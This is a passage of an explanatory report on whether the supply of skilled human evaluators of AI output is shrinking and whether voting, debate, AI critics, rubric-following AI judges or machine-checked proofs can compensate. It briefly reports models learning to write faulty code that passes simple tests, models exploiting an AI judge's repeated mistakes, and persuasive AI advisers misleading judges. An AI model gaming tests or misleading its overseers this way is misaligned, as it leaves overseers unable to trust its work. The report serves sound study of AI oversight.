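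An employer could look for signs of decline, such as supervisors spending less time on each review while approving just as much. A more direct method is to plant known errors in the AI's output and see who catches them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse to judge performance. Staff might also learn to satisfy the measure without checking any better, for instance by leaving a document open longer before approving it.

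The paper recommends combining several of these remedies, some of which are the researchers' own untested proposals. It offers no trial showing that the combination keeps experts skilled.

### Can reviewing AI output serve as practice?

Experts who spend their days reviewing AI output are at least practising judgement. Cash and colleagues argue that people get better at the particular tasks they practise. If so, reviewing should help experts stay good at reviewing. But people also need to find out when they were wrong, and they rarely do in ordinary reviewing.

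Suppose a reviewer checks 100 AI reports a week, two of which contain serious errors, and catches one. If the reviewer never hears about the other, they seem to have caught every error. The accountants used to get frequent questions from the tax agency, which showed them where their reports were unclear or wrong. The program prevented most of those questions and so removed much of that feedback.

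An employer could restore it by planting, say, ten errors a week in the AI's output and revealing them afterwards, so that the reviewer learned which kinds they tended to miss. The errors would have to resemble the AI's own, since planting spelling mistakes would mainly train people to find spelling mistakes. Some should be omissions, like the accountants' missing depreciation records. Reviewers would also need to see which sound reports they had wrongly rejected.

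The feedback should explain how the reviewer could have noticed the error and come soon enough for them to remember why they accepted the report. It also has to come from a source more reliable than the reviewer or the AI that wrote the report, such as a later correction, a test result or another expert's independent check. On tasks without clear right answers, several experts may have to compare their reasons, which takes a lot of expert time.

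Reviewing without feedback could even teach the wrong lessons. In *AI as Teammate*, a theoretical paper on medical training, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) argue that passive use of AI help can lead to mis-skilling, which is hard to detect because it looks like real learning. They cite an experiment in which medical students who saw misleading AI explanations diagnosed less accurately than students who saw no explanation. Experienced doctors might resist such explanations better, but they too would need a way to discover that an explanation was wrong.

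Reviewing may also fail to preserve the knowledge that people gained by doing the work themselves. One senior engineer told Anthropic that they could judge Claude's answers because they had learned software engineering "the hard way". Shen and Tamkin found that programmers learned more when they had to fix their own errors, which suggests how such knowledge forms, but those programmers were learning something new. To test whether reviewing preserves existing knowledge, an experiment could have one group of established experts only review AI output, with feedback, while another group also did some of the work unaided.

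Planted errors would allow a comparison of the groups. They could also be used to track individuals over time, which the Polish study couldn't do. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60% in the share of planted errors a reviewer catches, an employer would need to plant about 80 errors before the fall and 80 after it. At ten a week, each round of testing would take eight weeks.

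## Is the number of skilled evaluators falling?

Nobody publishes a count of the people able to evaluate AI output, so no statistic directly shows whether their number is falling. Governments count lawyers, and job sites count adverts for "data annotators", who label or grade material for training AI, but neither figure measures how many of those people would notice a false explanation in a fluent essay.

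The available measures of the number of skilled evaluators are indirect, and any of them can change while that number stays the same. The number of graduates is a count of degrees, which may now certify less practice than they used to. Entry-level hiring shows how many people go on practising a profession after university. Pay for expert evaluators shows how hard companies compete for them, and the cost of training new ones shows how easily companies could find more.

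### What companies pay

In October 2026, recruiters were offering civil rights lawyers up to $400 an hour to help train AI models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. Condensed matter physicists could earn $170 an hour and software engineers up to $120. Data annotator ranked fourth on LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing jobs in America. Experts made up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work.

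Most of this work pays far less than $400. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (AITraining.jobs, 2026) listed 4,968 open roles on 5 December 2026, with a median advertised rate of $50 an hour. *The AI Training Rate Card*, also from AITraining.jobs, lists a typical rate for experts in law, medicine and finance of $300 on one platform and $24 on another. The gap is so wide that the platforms are probably buying very different kinds of work.

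Some advertised jobs require little specialist experience. Mercor, which recruits experts for AI companies, advertises a role called *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* that pays current or recent master's students $50 to $60 an hour to write research questions, answers and evaluation material. Applicants have a three-minute conversation with an AI interviewer and then take a short paid test. Mercor seems to expect plenty of suitable applicants.

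High pay doesn't show that experts are becoming rarer. If there were fewer experts and demand stayed the same, companies would pay more and hire fewer of them. Recruitment appears to be growing, so high pay more likely reflects rising demand. Supply could still be falling at the same time.

Demand may have a long way to rise. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* looked at 29 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems. Only 208 of 923 American occupations had a task that these benchmarks covered with at least five questions, including 12 of the 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. Mercor would profit from filling these gaps, but the count suggests that companies have barely started hiring experts in many fields.

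### The case that top evaluators are scarce

Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that the best evaluators are scarce and will become scarcer relative to demand. They focus on people who write benchmark questions. Suppose two AI models both answer the same 90 of a benchmark's 100 questions correctly. Only the other ten can show which model is better. As models improve, fewer questions can distinguish between them, so somebody has to write harder ones.

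Their model expresses the usefulness of a question as

usefulness = φ(difficulty − AI capability) × (1 − exposure)

The function φ is highest when the question's difficulty matches the ability of the best models, because a question that they all get right or all get wrong can't distinguish between them. Exposure runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well models or their developers already know the question, for example because it appeared in training data.

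Esposito and Zhang call the people who can write the hardest questions the "evaluative 1%". These people need to know their subject deeply, use judgement that nobody can reduce to rules, understand how AI systems fail, and know how to design a test. Requiring all four can shrink a pool quickly. Suppose 10,000 doctors know their subject well enough, and one in five of them has each of the other three qualities, independently of the rest. Only 80 would have all four. Esposito and Zhang add that hiring ten thousand less expert people wouldn't replace a hundred of the best, because the larger group would mostly write questions that current models find easy.

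The argument is plausible, but it uses "1%" as a label, not a measured figure. The model also assumes the cost of a question rises ever more steeply with its difficulty. Writing a question that the best AI systems can't answer correctly is harder than most evaluation, so a shortage of people who can do it needn't mean a shortage of people who can spot a bad essay.

The paper's evidence comes from micro1, a company that supplies professionals for AI training and evaluation, and covers more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average they earned 15 to 25% more per hour than they reported earning in their main jobs. Those with the most difficult tasks and the scarcest credentials earned 35 to 50% more, while those with routine tasks earned almost no premium. After adjusting for field, credentials and experience, the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for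 the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter.

These figures show that companies pay extra for difficult judgement, but without a trend over time, we can't tell whether the people who provide it are becoming rarer. An average premium of 15 to 25% is also fairly modest, and professionals might want that much just to make up for irregular contract work.

micro1 makes its money by recruiting, vetting and placing these experts, so it benefits if AI companies believe that good evaluators are hard to find. This doesn't make its figures wrong, but Esposito and Zhang took them from a manuscript that was still in preparation, and data from a buyer of expert labour or a neutral body would be more convincing. Esposito and Zhang call for a public "benchmark observatory" that would track evaluators' characteristics along with the state of the tests.

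### What it costs to train an evaluator

*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026), an academic study, shows in more detail how hard good evaluators are to find. An AI model drafted descriptions of short video clips, trained people criticised them, and the model used the criticism to rewrite each description. A critic might have to notice that a surfer starts in a crouch rather than on his knees, or that the camera is moving forward when the draft says it is zooming in.

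More than 600 people applied, and the researchers recruited mainly among people who already made films, games or animations. About 30 scored above 90% on the exams and formed the main pool. Around 20 of them worked on full descriptions, and only about eight became reviewers who checked the others' work. Professional experience alone was evidently not enough to score above 90%, since most professionals scored 80 to 90% within their first two or three exams.

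Training annotators was the project's largest cost. A new annotator typically needed one and a half to three months of paid training, which was the main reason the researchers limited their first release to about 4,000 videos. In a larger project, training costs would rise with each new kind of task that needed its own specialists.

The project also gives some grounds for optimism, because a few motivated people without a film background, including some of the researchers, reached a professional standard after more than three months of training. So an organisation that is willing to pay can train evaluators in months for a narrow visual skill with clear definitions. Judging legal arguments or safety research takes much more background knowledge, so training evaluators for those would probably take longer.

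Low pay may have made recruitment harder. Annotators earned a base rate of $30 for ten videos that took about 15 minutes each, or about $12 an hour. A company paying several times as much might have attracted stronger applicants who needed less training.

### Fewer first jobs in exposed occupations

Many professionals learn to judge work in their first jobs, where they do routine tasks and senior colleagues correct them. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month to see whether such jobs are disappearing. It ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and compared the higher-ranked occupations with the lower-ranked ones.

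Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The figures of 13% and 16% in earlier versions of the study were calculated differently. Measured the same way, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

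The gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may replace knowledge that people can write down, which is the core of formal education, more easily than what senior staff have learned from experience. If so, employers would keep the people best able to check AI while training fewer successors.

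The researchers stress that they haven't shown AI caused the gap. Occupations more and less exposed to AI were already diverging in some ways before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they control for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in the payroll data than in national surveys. The exposed occupations also include customer service, where most future evaluators of legal or scientific work would not have trained.

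A later study, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026), found no significant rise in unemployment among new graduates as a whole. In the US government's monthly household survey, the unemployment rate for graduates aged 22 to 25 in summer 2026 was no higher than the usual summer peak, and it had not risen significantly compared with the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader measure showed no significant increase either.

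Both findings could be right. If a graduate can't find a programming job and takes one in a warehouse instead, unemployment doesn't rise, but the graduate no longer practises programming. Fairlie and Wu list other recent studies on both sides and describe the question as unresolved. The supply of evaluators depends less on whether graduates have jobs than on whether those jobs teach them to judge specialist work.

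### Young mathematicians who may leave

People can also decide to leave a profession before it stops hiring them. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October 2026 for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026). Of those who answered the question, 69.9% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. More than three-quarters said they were less motivated to do research, according to DeepTech's Chinese news article on the survey, *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026).

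The survey didn't measure how much the chances of staying had fallen, so we can't infer from the 70% figure how many people will leave. If each of the 70% previously had an even chance of staying and now has a 40% chance, while everyone else still has an even chance, the number who stay would fall by 14%. The true effect could be much smaller or larger.

Brandenberger and colleagues say the survey isn't a rigorous study. They distributed it through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats, and people worried about AI may have been more eager to answer. On the other hand, almost everyone answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated solutions to open problems, so opinions may have become gloomier since.

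One respondent described how early practice could disappear. Their first paper came from simple but tedious calculations that an older student needed, and that student then became their mentor. AI could now do those calculations. The respondent urged mathematicians to keep giving students such projects anyway, because small projects are how students learn.

Mathematicians who leave universities keep their skills. Some may go to AI companies and evaluate AI, and one respondent was considering a move into AI safety. That would increase the number of people available for oversight in the short run. But if those who leave would have taught the next generation, fewer new mathematicians would be trained.

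### Why a shortage would appear slowly

An example with invented numbers shows how changes in recruitment and skill would affect the total. Suppose a country has 100,000 skilled evaluators. Each year 4% of them retire or leave, and 4,000 new ones join, so the total stays the same. If N is the number of evaluators, d the share lost each year and J the number of joiners, then

N(next year) = (1 − d) × N(this year) + J

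The total settles where losses equal joiners, at J / d. If joiners fall to 2,800 a year, that is 70,000. If another 3% of evaluators also lose the skill each year, d becomes 7% and the total settles at 40,000. After t years the total is

N(t) = J/d + (N(0) − J/d) × (1 − d)^t

| Years from now | Fewer joiners | Fewer joiners and 3% a year losing the skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 94,000 | 82,000 |
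| 10 | 90,000 | 69,000 |
| 20 | 83,000 | 54,000 |
| 40 | 76,000 | 43,000 |
| Eventually | 70,000 | 40,000 |

The number of skilled evaluators falls slowly because each year's new evaluators are a small part of the total. A 30% cut in new evaluators lowers the total by only 1.2% in the first year. A survey accurate to within 3% might not detect the decline until the third year, so counting new evaluators would give earlier warning.

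Training adds a further delay. If it takes ten years to go from first-year university student to expert, first-year students who began relying on chatbots in 2023 would not become experts until about 2033. Until then, even a perfect count of experts couldn't show whether their education had suffered.

Loss of existing skill would reduce the number of skilled evaluators much faster, because it affects everyone and not just newcomers. If 3% of evaluators lost the skill each year while 4,000 people a year kept joining, the total would be about 78,000 after ten years, a larger drop than from the 30% cut in joiners alone. The evidence that experts lose skill this way is still thin, so the right-hand column shows what could happen and is not a forecast.

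The total would also recover slowly. If the number of joiners fell to 2,800 a year for ten years and then returned to 4,000, the total would rise only from 90,000 to about 93,000 over the next ten years.

### Why the supply might hold up

By the same formula, the total can also grow. If 4% leave each year, 5,000 joiners a year would eventually raise it to 125,000, and high pay gives people a reason to join. High pay can also draw existing experts into evaluation work much sooner than it can raise the total. If 10% of 100,000 capable people do evaluation work, AI companies have 10,000 evaluators. If the number of capable people fell to 70,000 but better pay attracted 15% of them, the companies would have 10,500.

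Pay is less certain to produce new experts. A student choosing a degree has to believe that the work will still exist in ten years, and Mercor states in its advert that projects may end early. A company that hires people by the hour also has little reason to fund years of training, especially if a competitor could then hire the people it trained. Esposito and Zhang point out that the producer of a good benchmark likewise pays the full cost but gets only part of the benefit, since regulators and other companies use it too. They therefore expect companies to invest too little, and they recommend public funding.

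Professions could also start training people's judgement deliberately. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch of MIT (2026) expect mathematicians to move from competing to prove theorems towards understanding, judging and explaining what AI produces. They want universities to rely more on talks, discussion, oral exams and mentoring to train and hire mathematicians, instead of treating published papers as decisive. If other fields did the same, graduates might judge work better than their predecessors did. The proposal is recent, though, and requires senior mathematicians to give students a lot of their time.

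AI tutoring might increase the number of skilled evaluators by reaching people who never had access to good teaching. A tutor like the one in the Harvard physics trial could help students in places with few specialists. But judging work in a subject takes more than knowing the subject. More people would also have to finish the long training that follows, and some employers seem to be offering fewer of the jobs that provide it.

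The strongest reason not to worry about a decline is that oversight may not need many people. InstructGPT used 40 contractors, and Cen and colleagues relied on only about eight reviewers. A model trained on the annotators' unreviewed criticisms picked the better of two descriptions 73% of the time, compared with 90% for a model trained on the reviewed criticisms. If eight good reviewers can improve a whole dataset that much, a country with 40,000 evaluators has enough for many projects.

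The danger is greater in small specialities. If the number of evaluators fell from 100,000 to 40,000 and every field shrank by the same proportion, a field of ten experts would have four left. Those four might all work for the companies whose systems need checking, or they might disagree with one another. Nobody could replace them quickly.

### AI changes faster than people can train

The number of evaluators changes over decades, but the work they need to judge now changes within months. In the invented example, the number of evaluators takes about 17 years to fall halfway from 100,000 to 70,000. According to Esposito and Zhang, AI systems passed human performance on SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, within 18 months of its introduction.

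Mathematics has changed even faster. Brandenberger and colleagues note that an AI model disproved one well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős in May 2026, and that OpenAI released more than 700 solutions that October. A student who began a doctorate in 2022 would have chosen their training without knowing that judging AI proofs might become part of the job.

A rise in the required standard can therefore cause a shortage even if nobody loses any skill. In the earlier example of a million graduates, about 22,800 were at least two standard deviations above the average. If AI's errors became so subtle that only people at least 2.5 standard deviations above the average could catch them, the number who qualify would fall by 73%, to about 6,200. By comparison, ten years of reduced recruitment cut the number of evaluators by only 10%.

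Demand can also shift from human checking to computer checking. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks. DeepTech reports that the proof ran to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that the computer confirmed it before anyone had understood it. Reading it at 1,000 lines a day would take more than 46 years.

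Extra referees would not have helped much with that proof, because its steps could be checked without any. Mathematicians still have to work out what ideas it contains and where else they apply, which a program can't determine by checking the code. Training in one kind of checking can therefore go out of date before people complete it. Even the video annotators needed up to three months to learn a single task, and by the time such training ends, a new model may be making different mistakes. A broad education in a subject takes far longer, but it is more likely to remain useful when the mistakes change.

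## Can AI help or larger numbers make up for less skilled evaluators?

A company that can't find enough skilled evaluators could hire a larger number of less skilled ones and accept the majority's judgment. It could also give evaluators AI help, or have AI systems apply standards that a few experts wrote. If any of these worked well enough, the number of skilled evaluators could fall without weakening oversight.

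### When a majority vote works

Suppose n people each say which of two answers is correct. Each is right with probability p, which is more than ½, and their mistakes are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Hoeffding's bound, a result from probability theory, guarantees that the majority will be wrong no more than a share δ (delta) of the time if

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2(p − ½)²)

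Here ln is the natural logarithm, and p − ½ is how much more accurate each judge is than a coin toss. For a 5% error rate, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3. The formula gives 17 judges if each is right 80% of the time, 38 at 70%, 150 at 60% and 600 at 55%. These numbers are higher than necessary. An exact calculation shows that 7 judges are enough at 80% and fewer than 70 at 60%.

Using more evaluators can therefore make up for a moderate loss of skill. But the formula squares the amount by which each evaluator's accuracy exceeds 50%, so if that margin falls to a third, about nine times as many evaluators are needed.

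Voting fails when the typical evaluator is wrong more often than right. In the Columbus essay example, when 40% of evaluators recognised the flat-Earth myth, a randomly chosen evaluator picked the sound essay 55% of the time. A majority vote among 600 such evaluators would almost always pick the sound essay. When only 20% recognised the myth, a randomly chosen evaluator picked the sound essay 40% of the time. A majority of 150 such evaluators would pick the wrong essay at least 95% of the time, and adding more evaluators would make that mistake more likely.

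Shared mistakes also weaken a vote among judges who usually do better than chance. Statisticians measure the sharing with a correlation, ρ (rho), which is 0 when mistakes are unrelated and 1 when everyone errs together. A group of n judges then gives about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.2, 150 judges are worth about five, and no larger group is worth more than that. Evaluators who all learned their history from the same chatbot might share more mistakes than those who read different books.

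Adding evaluators helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. In fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind, individuals were right 75.1% of the time when judging whether AI-written sentences were accurate. Taking the majority judgment of about five people raised this only to 80.6%, whereas five independent judges would have reached about 90%. Some sentences were probably difficult for nearly everyone.

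### Non-experts with a chatbot

AI help could raise each person's accuracy instead. In the 2022 sandwiching test by Bowman and colleagues, non-experts used a chatbot to answer four-option exam questions and questions about a long story they had only five minutes to consult.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
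| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78% | 86% |
| Experts or untimed readers (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

On the story questions, combining votes added about one percentage point when people worked alone, but nine when they used the model. Voting and AI help can therefore reinforce each other.

These results leave out the best participant on each task, because the test was meant for people who lacked the necessary knowledge or skill. Those two participants scored 84% and 89% without the model, above the others' average with it. The others still needed some judgement to use the model well. They learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic, and to ask about each option in a fresh conversation to see whether its answers conflicted. The researchers also revealed the correct answer after each question, which nobody can do for an evaluator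 whose task has no known answer.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the exam results and found that people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They suspect that many participants succeeded by answering what they already knew and trusting the model on everything else. This strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't. Better models or weaker education would shrink this advantage.

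The researchers then gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, which few participants would know much about. People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to a model that was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by copying its answers. Having people first read the model's arguments for both options helped them when the model was wrong, but didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy.

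In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer although the model had first chosen the wrong one. In 40 of these, they got contradictory statements from the model, worked out the answer from separate pieces of information, or both. But if a model were consistently wrong, people would have no contradictions to find.

More time and web access did not solve the problem. In a second experiment, 106 freelancers saw a model's answer to each of 48 questions and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. The half who also received the model's suggestions on what to look up scored 73%, and the others scored 74%. Research made people more confident in the model's answer even when that answer was wrong, because they tended to notice whatever supported it.

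Ten more people did the same research without any AI and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment. The group was small, but the spread in its scores suggests that finding the right person can matter more than giving everyone this kind of help.

### Two debaters and a judge

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether debate could help a judge who lacked the relevant knowledge. Two people who had read a science-fiction story argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge hadn't read the story and saw only their arguments and short quotations from it. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

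When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, judges scored 78% with debate and 80% with a single adviser. GPT-4 used evidence poorly and was bad at defending wrong answers, so judges could often tell when it was wrong without an opponent's help. According to Recchia and colleagues, Khan and colleagues later found that stronger AI advisers persuaded judges more often and made them less accurate. But debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in Khan's experiments, where the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't.

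Michael and colleagues' judges didn't know the stories, but they weren't unskilled. Of the 19 participants, 12 were on New York University's debate team. The better half of the judges were right at least 90% of the time, and the top two judged all 36 of their debates correctly. When judges were wrong, they had missed a clear argument from the honest side in 38% of debates, followed a false intuition in 29% and stopped after one round in 25%. Debate seems to let skill at following an argument replace some knowledge of the subject, and writing and criticising essays might teach that skill.

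Later experiments tested judges who start with mistaken beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI debates raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while a single AI adviser slightly lowered it. People reached 70.1% accuracy with debate, while AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a harder test with 507 people. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and the questions concerned little-known scientific and technical developments. The researchers had about half the judges start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not much better than chance, while a single adviser made no significant difference.

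The researchers also combined people's verdicts. After a debate, individuals were right about 61.3% of the time. Small groups of them were right 62.5% of the time by majority vote and 65.3% when more confident people's votes counted for more, so most of the improvement came from the debate, not the voting. Discussion within groups did not improve accuracy further.

Confidence was more useful for deciding which verdicts to keep. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they supplied only 28% of the verdicts, so someone else would have to judge the rest.

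AI judges gained less from debate than people did. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Enlarging a panel of AI judges from three to seven brought no significant gain. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven drawn from different models, but it didn't help panels of copies of one model, which probably share mistakes.

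Even where debate works, it may become less reliable as AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of four oversight games. For a given gap in ability between overseer and AI system, debate succeeded most often, but all four games succeeded less often as the system became stronger.

### Critics and fact-checkers

An AI system can point out the faults in an answer instead of arguing for it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise AI-written code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the models' criticism to human criticism 63% of the time, and the models found more bugs than paid human reviewers did. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless".

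But the critics sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic found about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer false ones. That left human reviewers mainly to recognise false alarms, which still requires understanding the code.

Jain and colleagues had people check only the sentences on which an AI fact-checker's repeated attempts disagreed, and accepted the AI's verdict on the rest. The AI alone was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, more often than people were. But on the 280 sentences given to people, they were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Dividing the work this way raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

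People did better still when they saw the web pages and quotations the AI had found, but not its reasoning or verdict. This raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they tended to follow the AI even when it was wrong.

This arrangement greatly reduces the need for human skill. People judged only 15% of the sentences, so if their accuracy fell by ten percentage points, overall accuracy would fall by about 1.5 points. But even perfect reviewers couldn't have raised overall accuracy above about 93.5%, because the AI was confidently wrong about some 125 sentences that no reviewer saw.

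Unaided accuracy also rose with practice, from 75.1% to 82.7%, when the researchers later tested the same pool of people again. This was a larger gain than voting had produced. For these more practised people, the AI's evidence no longer made a significant difference, and seeing its full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Help designed for novices may therefore not suit skilled evaluators.

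### Asking experts only what they know

Some questions cross so many fields that no single expert can answer them. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses the fact that specialists can often rule out answers in their own field. For example, a cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure it isn't heart disease.

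Suppose each question has K possible answers, each belonging to a different specialist's field. The researchers choose one of these specialists at random and ask whether the answer lies in their field. If the specialist says no, that rules out one option. A wrong answer from the AI system has a 1 in K − 1 chance of being the option ruled out, while a right answer never is. If q is the share of questions on which the system avoids the ruled-out option, its accuracy A is therefore

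A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

If each question has four options and one has been ruled out, a system that avoids that option 90% of the time is right on about 70% of questions. Evaluators can calculate this accuracy without knowing any of the correct answers.

However, ruling out one option tells researchers less than naming the right one, so matching the precision of 100 full answers in this example takes about 386 rejections, or about 1,243 with ten options. Any error in q is also multiplied by K − 1, so specialists who sometimes rule out the correct answer could make a good system look much worse than it is.

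Yin and colleagues tested the method on medical and financial questions and used its estimates to improve AI agents automatically. The method removes the need for someone who knows every field, but each specialist still has to be reliable in their own field. It also requires a list of possible answers, which an essay task doesn't have.

### AI judges that follow experts' rules

A company can get more from each expert by turning their standards into instructions for an AI judge. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, did this for AI answers about the news. They interviewed senior specialists about how they assess such answers, wrote rules from the interviews, and had other experts use the rules to label examples. They then adjusted an AI judge until it reproduced those labels.

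One of the judge's tasks was to spot unsuitable sources, such as commercial pages or state-controlled outlets. On new examples, its agreement with the experts, corrected for chance (κ), was 0.79. The researchers also gave two AI coding agents a brief description of the task and asked them to devise their own way of rating sources. κ was 0.03 for Claude Code's version and 0.30 for Codex's.

The unguided agents may have been able to judge sources despite that gap. They didn't know which categories the experts counted as bad, and they had only one chance to revise their work, without seeing any expert labels. A human newcomer given the same brief description might also have chosen different rules. The experiment shows that developers can't expect a capable model to guess a profession's standards.

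The guided judge was much less reliable when it rated the sources of a whole answer. Its ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.37, compared with 0.14 and 0.16 for the unguided agents. Most of the paper's authors work at Forum AI, which builds judges of this kind, so a test by an independent group would be useful. They acknowledge that a different panel of equally qualified experts might have set different standards.

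*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results for law and finance. For it, 182 professionals wrote 1,100 realistic tasks and 19,356 criteria for marking the answers, about 18 per task. On a sample of 101 tasks, AI judges and human experts decided whether each answer met each criterion. The experts agreed with each other at a κ of 0.59. Two of the AI judges agreed with the experts at about 0.60, and a third at 0.54.

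The AI judges' task was much easier than evaluating legal advice from scratch. An expert had already decided what a good answer must contain, how much each point mattered and which mistakes would be serious. The judges only had to check answers against those criteria. If the criteria omitted a serious mistake, the judges would have no instruction to penalise it.

An AI judge can agree with experts as often as they agree with each other and still be less useful than another expert. Two experts may make different mistakes, which a third can help to correct. An AI judge repeats the same mistakes across the answers it marks, and a model trained on those marks could learn to exploit them.

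Even so, this saves experts a lot of time. At five minutes each, marking a million answers would take an expert more than 83,000 hours, while writing standards and labelling examples might take a few hundred hours per field. Experts would have to repeat some of that work as the subject and the AI systems changed, and each new field would need its own experts.

### When a computer can check every step

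Formal proofs need even fewer human judges. The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026) that OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption in computer science, in October 2026. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve a problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. In 3-SAT, each variable must be set to true or false so as to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables.

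The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the result came with a machine-checked proof in Lean. Nobody had to read every line to know that the conclusion followed, as with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

People still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended claim. The hypothesis is false if, for every positive number ε (epsilon), however small, some algorithm solves 3-SAT in at most about 2^(εn) steps. If someone wrote "for some ε" instead of "for every ε", the statement would be trivial, because trying every combination of values would satisfy it. Lean would accept a correct proof of either version.

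To notice that difference, someone has to understand both the hypothesis and the formal language. But they only have to read the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof. Many specialists will do this for a famous problem, but perhaps none will for an obscure result, or for one of thousands that an AI system produces in a week.

Software tests have a more serious form of the same weakness. The models Wen and colleagues studied learned to write faulty code that passed simple tests. A program that passes its tests is correct only if the tests cover what its users need, so someone with enough skill has to notice which test is missing.

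Developers can also make parts of a fuzzy task verifiable. A program could check that the books cited in the Columbus essay exist and that the quotations are accurate. It couldn't determine whether the explanation as a whole fits the evidence, since an essay can quote real books accurately and still base its argument on a myth.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (November 2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. If they are right, AI is improving fastest on the tasks that least need human evaluators. Evaluators would then spend more of their time on open-ended work, where AI's answers are less reliable and can't be checked against an answer key.

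### How much expertise is still needed

For routine work whose answers can be looked up, such as checking simple facts, ordinary evaluators with well-designed AI help can probably replace many specialists. Experts are still needed to test the arrangement, but their work does not grow in proportion to the number of answers judged. By a version of Hoeffding's bound, 738 randomly chosen cases are enough to estimate an AI judge's accuracy to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. The same sample size is enough whether the judge marks ten thousand answers or a billion, although each field and each major change to the system would need a new sample.

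Rare but serious errors take more work to find. If one answer in 1,000 contains a dangerous mistake, experts must check about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If they recognise only half of such mistakes, they must check about 6,000. Checking more answers can make up for missed mistakes in this case, but not if there is a kind of mistake that none of the experts recognise.

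Professional work such as legal advice needs experts to decide what counts as a good answer and to handle cases their written standards don't cover. A few dozen experts might be enough for one specialised field, but a system covering all of law or medicine could need hundreds. AI judges could then do most of the marking.

Skilled evaluators are hardest to replace in safety assessments of new AI systems. Researchers can't measure how often a panel is right about a system's hidden goals without confirmed cases to test it on, so they can't know whether a majority vote would correct the panel's mistakes or make them more likely. A vote among seventeen experts who were each right 80% of the time would be reliable if their mistakes were independent. If those mistakes had a correlation of 0.2, perhaps because the experts all trusted the same kind of experiment, the seventeen would be equivalent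 to only about four independent experts.
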